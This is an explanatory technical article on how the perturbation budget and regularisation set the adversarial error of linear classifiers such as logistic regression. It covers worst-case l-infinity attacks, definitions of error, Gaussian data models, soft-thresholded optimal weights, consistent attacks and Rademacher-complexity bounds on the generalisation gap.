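# How perturbation size and regularisation strength set the adversarial error of linear classifiers

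## What is measured when a linear classifier is attacked?

A linear classifier assigns an input x to one of two classes. The input is a list of d numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products to get a score, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d, and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Logistic regression and linear support vector machines both work this way but set the weights differently.

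An adversarial attack is a small change to an input that makes a classifier mislabel it. Most research on these attacks concerns neural networks, but linear classifiers are also vulnerable, and the worst possible attack on them has an exact formula. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). The classifier mislabelled 1.6% of the original images and 99% after an attack that changed each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

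The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any one input coordinate. The regularisation strength, λ, sets how heavily training penalises large weights. Their effects on the error depend on which error one means, and papers use nearly the same words for several different quantities.

### The classifier and its training

The true label y is either +1 or −1. The product y w·x, called the margin, is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size is the distance of the score from zero. Many classifiers also add a constant to the score. The attacker cannot change this constant, so it shifts the clean and attacked scores equally.

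Counting mistakes gives the 0-1 error, which is hard to minimise directly because it jumps. Logistic regression minimises a smooth substitute, the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)). The loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero, sinks towards zero as the margin grows, and rises almost in a straight line as the margin becomes more negative. Training picks the w that minimises

average logistic loss over the n training examples + λ × penalty(w).

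The L2 or ridge penalty is the sum of the squared weights, and the L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values. Values of λ from different papers are rarely comparable. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) averages the loss over the training set, as above, whereas *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) sums it. For the same λ, summing makes the penalty much weaker relative to the loss when n is large.

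### What the worst attack does to the margin

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input, and no entry of δ may exceed ε in absolute value. The largest absolute entry of a vector is its l-infinity norm, so this is called an l-infinity attack. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this limit by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that.

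The perturbation turns the margin y w·x into y w·x + y w·δ. The second term is a sum over coordinates, y w₁δ₁ + y w₂δ₂ + …, and each δᵢ occurs in only one of its terms. The limit on δᵢ does not depend on the other coordinates either. So the attacker can deal with the coordinates one at a time. To push y wᵢδᵢ as low as it will go, the attacker spends the whole allowance ε in the direction opposite to y wᵢ, which contributes −ε|wᵢ|. Adding up over all coordinates gives

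worst-case margin = y w·x − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d| is the L1 norm of the weights. Yin and colleagues write the proof out for the two labels separately. The result involves no approximation, although the same recipe, the "fast gradient sign method", is only approximate for neural networks. (If the input must stay within a fixed range, as pixel values must, the attacker may have less room, and ε‖w‖₁ is then an upper limit on the damage.) The cost ε‖w‖₁ does not depend on x: every input loses the same amount of margin, and the ones that flip are those that had less than that to begin with.

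For weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), the input x = (1, 0.5, −1) with label y = +1 has margin y w·x = 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and ‖w‖₁ = 3.5. With ε = 0.2, the worst attack moves x to (0.8, 0.7, −1.2) and reduces the margin by 0.7 to 0.3, so the prediction stays correct. With ε = 0.3, the margin drops by 1.05 and the prediction flips. The threshold is ε = 1/3.5, about 0.286. In general, a correctly classified input stays that way until ε reaches y w·x / ‖w‖₁, which is its distance from the decision boundary, measured by the largest change in any coordinate.

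The L1 norm appears here because the attack is limited in the l-infinity norm. The dual norm of w is the largest change in score that a perturbation of size 1 can produce, with size measured in whichever norm limits the attack. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, use this fact to relate the L1 norm to robustness against l-infinity attacks. If the limit applied to the Euclidean length of δ, the best perturbation would point along w, and the dual norm would be the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights. If the limit applied to the total absolute change, the attacker would put all of it on the coordinate whose weight has the largest absolute value, and the dual norm would be that value.

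Small changes to many coordinates can add up to a large change in the classifier's score. If the d weights have average absolute size m, the worst attack that moves each coordinate by at most ε shifts the score by εmd, which grows in proportion to the dimension d. If each coordinate instead moves by +ε or −ε independently at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is ε times the L2 norm of the weight vector. For weights of equal size on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the worst attack shifts the score √784 = 28 times as far as typical random noise of the same size per pixel.

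With more than two classes, the classifier has a weight vector w_k for each class k and picks the class with the highest score. The true class y leads a rival k by (w_y − w_k)·x. That is again a linear score, so the worst attack in favour of k cuts the lead by ε‖w_k − w_y‖₁. The attacker chooses the rival for which the least is left, which gives a worst-case margin of

min over k ≠ y of [(w_y − w_k)·x − ε‖w_k − w_y‖₁].

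A perturbation changes a multiclass linear classifier's decision only through the differences between the classes' weight vectors, so any component they share cancels. This is one reason Goodfellow and colleagues thought that an L1 penalty on all the weights overstates the threat, since a single perturbation can seldom line up with every class's weight vector at once.

### From the margin to adversarial training

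The logistic loss falls as the margin rises, so the attack that minimises the margin also maximises the loss. The worst-case loss on an example is therefore ln(1 + e^(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)). *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) uses the same step for attacks in other norms. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) starts its analysis of gradient descent from this loss.

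Adversarial training minimises the average of this worst-case loss over the training set, with or without an added penalty. For a neural network, each step requires a search for a damaging perturbation, and the search may miss the worst one. For a linear classifier, the formula gives the worst-case loss directly, so no search is needed. Adversarial training is then ordinary training with the L1 norm of the weights, multiplied by a budget ε_train, inside the loss, whereas an L1 penalty adds the same norm, multiplied by λ, outside the loss.

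### Which error, and which gap?

The clean error is the probability that the classifier mislabels a fresh, unperturbed input, where "fresh" means not used in training. The adversarial error is the probability that some perturbation within the budget makes the classifier mislabel a fresh input. By the formula above, this is the probability that y w·x falls below ε‖w‖₁. The boundary error is the adversarial error minus the clean error, or equivalently the share of fresh inputs that the classifier labels correctly without an attack but mislabels under one. The adversarial generalisation gap is the average loss or error under attack on fresh data minus the same average on the training data.

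Papers do not name these quantities consistently. Tanner and colleagues use "adversarial generalisation error" for the error on fresh data under attack, which Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, call the robust generalization error. Yin and colleagues use "adversarial generalization error" for the gap between the errors on training and fresh data, in both their theorems and their MNIST experiments. The lecture notes by Lala, Sheng and Bepler (2018), *Adversarially Robust Generalization*, call this difference a "gap", which avoids the ambiguity. A reader told that a penalty "reduces the adversarial generalisation error" therefore cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the classifier makes fewer mistakes under attack.

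An artificial problem shows how much these quantities can differ. Each input has three coordinates. The first equals the label y in 90% of cases and −y in the rest. The second is always 0.2y, which is reliable but small. The third is +1 or −1 at random, independently of the label. The budget is ε = 0.3. Suppose the training set has ten examples. The first coordinate matches the label in all ten (probability about 35%), and the third matches it in five. The table gives the errors of four classifiers, with the gap in percentage points.

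| Weights | Clean error | Adversarial error | Boundary error | Adversarial error on training data | Adversarial generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| (1, 6, 0) | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 |

Replacing the weights (0, 1, 0) with (1, 6, 0) lowers the adversarial error from 100% to 10% but raises the gap from 0 to 10 points. Moving from (1, 6, 0) to the coin-tossing classifier (0, 0, 1) raises the adversarial error to 50%, while both the gap and the boundary error drop to zero. A classifier that is wrong on every attacked input can still have a gap of zero, if it did just as badly in training. A large enough λ can therefore close the gap by worsening the fit to the training data.

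Clean and adversarial error also diverge on real data. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, revisited the 3-versus-7 task at ε = 0.25, where the undefended classifier had a clean error of 1.6% and an adversarial error of 99%. Their classifier with an L2 penalty, which they started from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, had a clean error of 4%, 2.4 points higher than the undefended classifier's, and an adversarial error of 59%, 40 points lower. Adversarial training gave errors of about 4% and 29%.

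In the formulas that Vilucchio and colleagues derive for Gaussian data, the clean error falls as the trained weights align more closely with the true rule, but the boundary error rises if nothing else changes. This is because the better classifier gets more of the inputs near its boundary right, so an attacker can turn more correct answers into errors.

All of these definitions keep the original label y after the attack, on the assumption that the change is too small to alter the input's true class. That assumption is disputable at ε = 0.25 on MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues held that people can still read such images, while Galloway and colleagues found attacked digits from their L2-penalised classifier ambiguous to humans. Some authors avoid the problem by allowing only consistent perturbations, which leave the true labelling rule's score unchanged.

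### Why smaller weights are not safer in themselves

Scaling down the weights reduces ε‖w‖₁ but does not make the classifier more robust. Multiplying w by any positive number c changes the worst-case margin to c(y w·x − ε‖w‖₁), which has the same sign as before, so the classifier makes the same predictions and fails at the same ε. Galloway and colleagues point out that all positive multiples of w define the same boundary, and that the length of w matters only through its effect on the loss during training.

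Scaling the weights does change the loss. In the worked example, the attack at ε = 0.2 leaves a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.55. With weights ten times as large, the margin is 3 and the loss is 0.05. At ε = 0.3, where the attack has flipped the predicted label, the larger weights raise the loss from 0.72 to 0.97. If the weights shrink and no prediction changes, an adversarial generalisation gap can therefore narrow when measured in loss but not when measured in 0-1 error.

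A penalty can affect the error only by changing the direction of w, meaning the relative sizes of the weights. It does this by changing how much each training example influences w. When a strong penalty keeps the weights small, all the margins lie near zero, where the logistic loss is almost linear, so every example has about equal influence. With an L2 penalty and classes of equal size, w then points roughly from the average of one class to the average of the other. When the penalty is weak and the weights grow large, examples with large positive margins have almost no loss, so the examples close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine the direction.

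Feng and Paudice define the robust margin of a training set as the largest value that the smallest worst-case margin can take when the L2 norm of w is fixed at 1. Without that condition, doubling the weights would double the margin.

### Two budgets, and the proportional limit

The budget ε_train used in adversarial training need not equal the attacker's budget ε. Ordinary training has ε_train = 0, and the 99% error above came from attacking such a classifier with ε = 0.25. Tanner and colleagues give the two budgets separate symbols, while Vilucchio and colleagues use one for both. For a fixed classifier, the adversarial error can never fall as ε grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one did. Changing ε_train produces a different classifier, whose error at a given ε may rise or fall.

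Much of the exact theory concerns the proportional limit, in which the number of training examples n and the dimension d both grow without bound while their ratio α = n/d stays fixed. If d were fixed instead, the weights would converge to their best values as n grew. In the proportional limit there are only about α examples per weight, so the harm from scarce data persists. Clean and adversarial error nevertheless stop depending on the particular training sample and converge to fixed values, which can be calculated from a small system of equations without any training run. For Gaussian inputs with labels from a noisy linear rule, Vilucchio and colleagues show that these values depend on the trained weights through three summaries: their overlap with the true weights, their L2 norm and their dual norm. With weights of similar size, the clean score grows like √d but the shift from an l-infinity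 attack with budget ε grows like εd. At a fixed ε the attack would eventually always succeed, so the theory shrinks ε like 1/√d. Its budgets are therefore in rescaled units and can't be compared directly with a figure such as 0.25 per pixel.

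## How fast does the error of a fixed classifier grow with the perturbation budget?

The worst attack lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, so the adversarial error is the share of fresh inputs whose margin lies below that amount. How fast this share grows with ε depends on how many inputs lie close to the decision boundary, which varies with the data. The growth can be calculated exactly for two simple models of the data. In the first, each class forms a cloud of points around its own centre. In the second, all inputs form a single cloud, and a linear rule divides it into two classes.

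### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose that the labels +1 and −1 are equally common and that an input with label y equals yμ plus random noise, where μ is a vector of d numbers. The noise is Gaussian and independent across coordinates, with standard deviation σ in each. The two classes then form identical round clouds centred at μ and −μ. Schmidt and colleagues introduced this model to the study of adversarial error.

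The margin of such an input is w·μ plus a weighted sum of the noise terms. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, and this one has standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the L2 norm of the weights. The margin falls below ε‖w‖₁ when this sum, counted in its own standard deviations, falls below (ε‖w‖₁ − w·μ)/(σ‖w‖₂). Therefore

adversarial error = Φ( (ε‖w‖₁ − w·μ) / (σ‖w‖₂) ),

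where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. For instance, Φ(−2) is 2.3%, Φ(−1) is 15.9% and Φ(0) is 50%. Setting ε = 0 gives the clean error.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derive this formula for attacks bounded in any norm, with the dual norm in place of the L1 norm. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, also state it for classes of unequal size. Both papers allow correlated noise, in which case the standard deviation of the score within a class replaces σ‖w‖₂.

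The budget enters the formula once, multiplied by ‖w‖₁/(σ‖w‖₂). Inside Φ the dependence on ε is a straight line, but the error itself follows an S-shaped curve. Its slope at any budget is

‖w‖₁/(σ‖w‖₂) × φ(z),

where z is the quantity inside Φ and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The slope is greatest at ε = w·μ/‖w‖₁, where the attack cancels the average margin and the error is 50%. For a classifier with a clean error of 2.3%, the curve is 7.4 times as steep at that point as at ε = 0. Extending a straight line from measurements at very small budgets would therefore badly underestimate the damage at moderate ones.

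Increasing the noise σ raises the clean error and flattens the curve of error against perturbation budget, but it does not change the budget at which the error reaches 50%.

### Dense and concentrated weights

The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ measures how widely the weights are spread over the coordinates. It is 1 if only one weight is nonzero, √k if k weights have equal size and the rest are zero, and √d if all d weights have equal size. The ratio always lies between 1 and √d. Weights that resemble independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero have a ratio of about 0.8√d, so a typical dense vector is close to the upper end.

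Two cases with d = 100 and σ = 1 show how much the spread of μ across coordinates affects the adversarial error. Both use w = μ, which gives the lowest possible clean error in this model. In the dense case, every mean is 0.2, so ‖μ‖₂ = 2, ‖μ‖₁ = 20 and the adversarial error is Φ(10ε − 2). In the concentrated case, one mean is 2 and the other 99 are zero, so both norms are 2 and the adversarial error is Φ(ε − 2).

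| Budget ε | Error, signal spread over 100 coordinates | Error, signal in one coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 3.6% |
| 0.3 | 84.1% | 4.5% |

Without an attack, the two problems are equally hard. At ε = 0.3, the dense classifier is less accurate than random guessing, while the concentrated classifier's accuracy has fallen by about two percentage points and would reach 50% only at ε = 2.

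No classifier can do better than chance in the dense case at ε = 0.2. The attacker can subtract 0.2 from every coordinate of a +1 input and add 0.2 to every coordinate of a −1 input, which centres both classes at the origin and makes them indistinguishable. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) make the same point in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* with stronger signals, σ = 1 and ε = 6/√d. If every mean is 6/√d, the best clean error is about one in a billion and the best adversarial error is 50%. If a single mean is 6 and the rest are zero, the best clean error is the same, but the best adversarial error is Φ(6/√d − 6), which is still below two in a billion at d = 10,000. Clean error is therefore a poor guide to how hard a problem is under attack, even when the means are known exactly.

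The dense case also shows why theorists take ε to be of order 1/√d. With ‖μ‖₂ = 2 spread evenly over d coordinates, the error is Φ(√d ε − 2). At ε = 0.02, the error is 3.6% for d = 100, 50% for d = 10,000 and 97.7% for d = 40,000, although the clean error is 2.3% in all three cases. If ε shrinks faster than 1/√d as the dimension grows, the attack's effect on the error tends to zero.

The 1/√d scale comes from dense weights, not from high dimension alone. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi instead set the budget in proportion to the size of μ, which for an l-infinity attack means its largest entry. They reason that an attacker who can shift inputs by 2μ can turn one class into the other and leave the classifier guessing. This entry is of order 1/√d when the signal is dense, so the two conventions agree there, but when one coordinate holds the signal, the relevant budgets are of order 1 for any d.

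### The best weights for a given budget

The weights w = μ minimise the clean error, but they need not minimise the adversarial error at a positive budget. The best linear classifier for a given ε is the one that makes

(w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂

as large as possible. A weight should have the same sign as the mean of its coordinate, because flipping a wrong sign raises w·μ and leaves both norms alone. The numerator is then the sum over coordinates of |w_j|(|μ_j| − ε). A coordinate with |μ_j| below ε lowers the numerator and raises the denominator, so its weight should be zero. For the remaining coordinates, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the ratio is largest when each |w_j| is proportional to |μ_j| − ε. The solution is

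w_j = sign(μ_j) × max(|μ_j| − ε, 0),

and the lowest adversarial error is Φ(−‖w‖₂/σ) for these weights. The operation on μ, which moves every mean towards zero by ε and stops at zero, is called soft thresholding. The solution applies as long as ε is smaller than the largest |μ_j|. Beyond that, the attacker can erase every mean and no classifier beats a coin.

Bhagoji and colleagues gave this solution in 2019 and also proved that no curved boundary can do better. Suppose the attacker shifts all inputs of a class by the same amount, cancelling each coordinate of the class mean that is smaller than ε in size and shrinking each larger one by ε. The two classes are then Gaussian clouds centred at w and −w, where w is the soft-thresholded μ. Any classifier's error on these shifted clouds is at least Φ(−‖w‖₂/σ). The linear classifier above has exactly this error under the worst attack, so both the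 classifier and the attack are optimal. Dan and colleagues restated the result in a simpler form that covers correlated noise. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes the best linear classifier as soft-thresholding the mean.

The table shows how much thresholding helps in an example with 101 coordinates and σ = 1. The first coordinate has mean 1.5 and the other hundred each have mean 0.1. The table compares w = μ with the best weights for ε = 0.05 and for ε = 0.1.

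| Weights: first coordinate; each of the others | Clean error | Error at ε = 0.05 | Error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5; 0.1 (best at ε = 0) | 3.6% | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| 1.45; 0.05 (best at ε = 0.05) | 4.1% | 6.3% | 9.3% |
| 1.4; 0 (best at ε = 0.1) | 6.7% | 7.4% | 8.1% |

Ignoring the hundred weak coordinates nearly doubles the clean error. But they also make up 10 of the 11.5 units of ‖μ‖₁, so they account for most of an attacker's effect on the classifier. At ε = 0.1 the attacker can reduce their means to zero, and a classifier that still relies on them has a higher adversarial error than one that ignores them. Bhagoji and colleagues trace such useful but fragile coordinates to a mismatch between the norm that limits the attack and the geometry of the noise.

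Every fixed classifier has its own S-shaped curve, and the lowest error attainable at each budget is the lower edge of all these curves. In the example, w = μ attains the lowest error at ε = 0, which is 3.6%. At ε = 0.1 the lowest error is 8.1%, but w = μ has an error of 12.2%. The gap opens because, as ε rises, the best classifier reduces and finally removes the weights on coordinates that have become harmful. The attacker also gains less from each further increase, since a coordinate's mean cannot be reduced further once it has reached zero. A classifier built for ε = 0 keeps its dense weights, and its error keeps climbing at the old rate. Estimating μ more accurately does not help if the estimate is then used as w. Dan and colleagues note that such a classifier generally keeps an excess adversarial error however many examples it has.

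The mismatch disappears if the attack is limited in Euclidean length and the noise is equally strong in all directions. The attacker then does best by shrinking μ towards the origin without changing its direction. When the classes are equally common, the same classifier is therefore best at every budget, as Dobriban and colleagues show, so robustness does not reduce clean accuracy.

Unequal class sizes bring back the conflict between clean and adversarial error, because minimising each one requires a different constant in the classifier's score. One example in Dobriban and colleagues has a signal of size 1, noise of size 1, a positive class that makes up 20% of inputs, and ε = 0.5. It has a single coordinate, so Euclidean and l-infinity attacks are the same. The threshold that minimises clean error is 0.69, and the formulas give errors of 11.2% clean and 20.8% under attack. The error under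 attack is higher than the 20% from always answering "negative", which no attack can change. Moving the threshold to 1.39 raises the clean error to 13.7% but lowers the error under attack to 18.6%. The attack brings the two classes closer together, which makes the difference in their sizes matter more.

### Labels from a linear rule

When the inputs come from two separate clouds and the clean error is low, few inputs lie near the boundary. The other model has no such gap because all inputs come from one Gaussian cloud around the origin, with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. The label is the sign of w⋆·x, where w⋆ is the true rule's weight vector. Tanner and colleagues study a more general version with correlated inputs and noisy labels.

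The clean error depends only on the angle between w and w⋆. Only two numbers about an input matter, its scores under the two rules, and these depend on where it lies in the plane that contains w and w⋆. In that plane the cloud is round. The two boundaries are lines through its centre, and the rules disagree in the two wedges between them. If the overlap c is the cosine of the angle between w and w⋆, then

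clean error = arccos(c)/π.

An overlap of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees and a clean error of 14.4%. Even an overlap of 0.99 gives a clean error of 4.5%.

The boundary error adds up the inputs that the attacker can reach and that the classifier had labelled correctly. Let ν be the distance of an input's score from zero, in standard deviations of the score. An input at distance ν has a correct label with probability Φ(cν/√(1 − c²)), which is one half at the boundary and rises towards 1 further out. An l-infinity attack can flip it if ν is below T = ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, the attacker's reach. Hence

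boundary error = ∫ from 0 to T of 2 Φ(cν/√(1 − c²)) φ(ν) dν.

Tanner and colleagues prove this integral formula for attacks whose size is measured by a weighted Euclidean norm. The kind of attack affects the integral only through its upper limit T. Adding the clean error to the integral gives the adversarial error. This equals the share of all inputs that the attack can move across the decision boundary, plus the share that are out of its reach but already misclassified.

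The next table compares the single-cloud model with two Gaussian classes that have the same clean error. The reach T combines the budget ε with the spread of the weights. For 100 equal weights, T = 1 corresponds to ε = 0.1.

| Case | Error at T = 0 | Error at T = 0.5 | Error at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clouds, clean error 14.4% | 14.4% | 28.6% | 47.4% |
| One cloud, overlap 0.9 | 14.4% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
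| One cloud, overlap 1 | 0% | 38.3% | 68.3% |

With a single cloud, the error climbs quickly from the start because scores are most common near zero, whereas with two well-separated classes it stays flat at small budgets. A more accurate classifier doesn't help much. At T = 1, the true rule has almost the same adversarial error as a rule that mislabels one clean input in seven, because nearly all the inputs that the less accurate rule mislabels are already within the attacker's reach.

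### Attacks that change the true label

The last row of that table shows a problem with the usual definition. The classifier there is the true rule, so an attack that changes its prediction also moves the input across the true boundary. The new prediction is correct for the altered input, and it counts as an error only because the definition keeps the original label.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate such cases from genuine failures. Their consistent attack must flip the classifier's prediction without changing the true rule's score. For a linear true rule this means w⋆·δ = 0, so the input can move only parallel to the true boundary. They define the consistent robust error as the share of fresh inputs that the classifier mislabels under some consistent perturbation within the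 budget, including those it mislabels with no perturbation. The consistent boundary error excludes inputs that are mislabelled with no perturbation.

When does a consistent attack exist? The constraint w⋆·δ = 0 means that subtracting any multiple of w⋆ from w does not alter w·δ. The attacker's influence on the score can therefore be no larger than ε‖w − νw⋆‖₁, for whatever number ν makes this smallest, and the attacker can achieve that much. Writing D for the smallest value of ‖w − νw⋆‖₁, a consistent l-infinity attack on x exists if and only if

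εD ≥ |w·x|.

The usual condition uses ‖w‖₁ instead of D. For example, suppose the true weights on four coordinates are (1, 1, 1, 1) and the classifier's weights w are (2, 1, 1, 0). Then ‖w‖₁ = 4. Subtracting the true weights once from w leaves (1, 0, 0, −1), so D = 2. An unrestricted attacker needs ε = 0.25 to reduce a score of 1 to zero. A consistent attacker needs ε = 0.5, and must lower the first coordinate and raise the last by the same amount to keep the true score unchanged.

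For Gaussian inputs and labels without noise, the consistent robust error at budget ε therefore equals the usual adversarial error at budget ρε, where ρ = D/‖w‖₁ is between 0 and 1. Both errors start at the clean error, but a consistent attacker needs 1/ρ times the budget to cause the same error. In the example above, ρ is one half, so the attacker needs twice the budget.

For classifiers trained with an L2 penalty, ρ approaches √(1 − c²) in the high-dimensional limit that Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) analyse. At an overlap of 0.9, ρ is 0.44 and the consistent error is 24.5% at T = 0.5 and 36.8% at T = 1, compared with 40.6% and 68.4% by the usual count. At an overlap of 1, the consistent error is zero at every budget. This removes the paradox that a perfect rule has an error of 68.3% at T = 1 by the usual count. Simulations with 500 coordinates agreed well with the predicted curves.

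Restricting the attacker in this way slows the growth of the error, but classifiers with dense weights remain vulnerable. If the overlap is below 1 and ε stays fixed while the dimension grows, the probability that a consistent attack exists still approaches 1. At the same overlap, a classifier is more vulnerable if its misaligned weight is on directions in which the data vary little, because those weights let the attacker shift the scores while adding little to their spread.

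The choice of definition can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. In the model with two clouds, the probability that an input belongs to class +1 depends only on μ·x, so a consistent perturbation must leave μ·x unchanged and cannot affect a classifier with w = μ. In the example with 101 coordinates, that classifier's consistent error stays at 3.6% for every budget. The classifier that uses only the first coordinate is the best one at ε = 0.1 under the usual definition, but its consistent error is higher. An attacker can move the first coordinate by 0.1 against the label and each of the other hundred by 0.015 in the opposite direction. These moves change μ·x by 0.15 in opposite directions and cancel, so the attack is consistent and the error is 8.1%, the same as under the usual definition. Soft thresholding is therefore optimal only if the definition also includes attacks that change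 the evidence for the label.

Whether they should count depends on what determines the label. A spammer's message remains spam however the spammer rewords it, so the usual adversarial error is the right measure in that case. If the label is a judgement about the input itself, such as which digit an image shows, an attack that turns a 3 into a 7 also changes the correct label, so answering 7 is not an error. Even then, the consistent error understates the damage, because a perturbation can change the true score slightly without changing the label. Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the consistent error as a lower bound on the damage from label-preserving attacks and the usual error as an upper bound.

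Bhagoji and colleagues checked how large an l-infinity budget has to be before an attacker can make a 3 and a 7 from MNIST identical. They computed the lowest error that any classifier, linear or not, could have on a sample of the images. It was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, which is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey. So at a budget of 0.25, where undefended logistic regression fails on 99% of these digits, the sampled images still contain enough information to tell the classes apart, though perhaps not in a form that a linear classifier can use.

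## Why does the gap between training and test error widen with the budget?

A classifier chosen without looking at the training data has almost no adversarial generalisation gap. Its adversarial error on 1,000 training examples is a sample average, which typically differs from the true value by no more than 1.6 percentage points, whatever the budget. Training widens the gap because it picks the weights that do best on those particular examples, and part of their success is luck. Theorists therefore try to bound the largest gap over all the classifiers that training could have picked. For linear classifiers, these bounds grow in proportion to the budget ε.

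### Rademacher complexity

Take n training examples z₁, …, z_n and give each one a random sign s_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a set F of functions is

Rad(F) = (1/n) × the average over the signs of max over f in F of [s₁f(z₁) + … + s_n f(z_n)].

Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in a set can match random signs. It is zero for a set that contains a single function, because the signs average out, and 1 for a set that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the n examples.

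For a loss that always lies between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − τ for every function in the set at once:

average loss on fresh data ≤ average loss on the training data + 2 Rad(losses) + 3√(ln(2/τ)/(2n)).

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) divides the proof into three steps. Replacing one training example changes the largest gap by at most 1/n, so the largest gap is probably close to its average. The next step replaces the average loss on fresh data with the average over a second sample of n examples. Swapping the i-th members of the two samples does not change the probabilities, so each difference can be multiplied by a random sign. Splitting the differences then leaves two identical terms, each equal to the Rademacher complexity, which gives the factor of 2.

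The last term of the bound is 0.13 for n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, and it does not depend on ε. The budget therefore affects the bound on the gap only through the complexity of the losses under attack.

A further inequality, due to Ledoux and Talagrand, limits the complexity of the losses to at most L times that of the margins, where L is the most the loss can change when the margin changes by 1. Yin and colleagues use the ramp loss for several classes, but it also works for two. It is 1 for margins up to zero, falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of γ, and stays there, so L = 1/γ. Since the ramp loss is never smaller than the 0-1 error, a bound on its average under attack also bounds the adversarial error.

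### What the attack adds to the complexity

Suppose training may choose any weights whose L_p norm is at most W. The L_p norm is (|w₁|^p + … + |w_d|^p)^(1/p), so p = 1 and p = 2 give the two norms used so far. Let q be the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. Yin and colleagues prove that

max{ Rad(clean), c εW d^(1/q)/√n } ≤ Rad(attacked) ≤ Rad(clean) + εW d^(1/q)/√n,

where Rad(clean) and Rad(attacked) are the complexities of the ordinary and the worst-case margins, and c is a constant between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the data. The quantity W d^(1/q) is the largest L1 norm that a weight vector in the set can have. The attack term is thus ε times the largest possible ‖w‖₁, divided by √n. Under an L2 limit it is εW√d/√n. Under an L1 limit, q is infinite and d^(1/q) is 1, so the dimension drops out.

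The proof begins with the worst-case margin, y w·x − ε‖w‖₁. Multiplying each margin by its sign and adding up gives

w·u − v‖w‖₁, with u = s₁y₁x₁ + … + s_n y_n x_n and v = ε(s₁ + … + s_n).

Without the attack, v is zero and the largest value of w·u is W‖u‖_q, because the L_q norm is the dual of the L_p norm. The clean complexity is the average of this value divided by n.

With the attack, the best w has the same sign as u in every coordinate, by the argument used for two Gaussian classes. The expression then becomes the sum of |w_j|(|u_j| − v). Its maximum is W times the L_q norm of the vector with entries max(|u_j| − v, 0). If v is positive, this is soft thresholding again. (Yin and colleagues omit the cut-off at zero. The theorem survives, but with a lower constant c half as large as their proof gives.)

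For the upper bound, a positive v can only shrink the entries. A negative v turns each entry into |u_j| + |v|, so by the triangle inequality the norm is at most ‖u‖_q + |v|d^(1/q). By Khintchine's inequality, the sum of n random signs has an average absolute value between √(n/2) and √n. The attack therefore adds at most a term of order εW d^(1/q)/√n. Since v is negative at most half the time, the added term is at most half the one in the theorem.

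For the lower bound, we pair each sequence of signs with its opposite. This flips the sign of v and leaves |u_j| unchanged, and the two entries for a coordinate add up to at least 2|u_j|. Applying the triangle inequality again shows that the attacked complexity is never below the clean one. When v is negative, every entry is also at least |v|, which gives the second lower bound, with c = 0.35.

Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, reached a similar upper bound at the same time and kept the factor of one half. They limit the L2 norm of the weights by M₂ and, for l-infinity attacks, the L1 norm by a separate number M₁. If no input is longer than R in Euclidean length, and the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most 1 per unit of margin, the average loss under attack exceeds its training value by at most

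2M₂R/√n + εM₁/√n + 3√(ln(2/τ)/(2n)).

The budget multiplies only the limit on the weights' L1 norm, regardless of which penalty kept the weights small. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also splits the complexity into a clean part plus the budget times an attack part, for attacks whose effect on the score varies by input.

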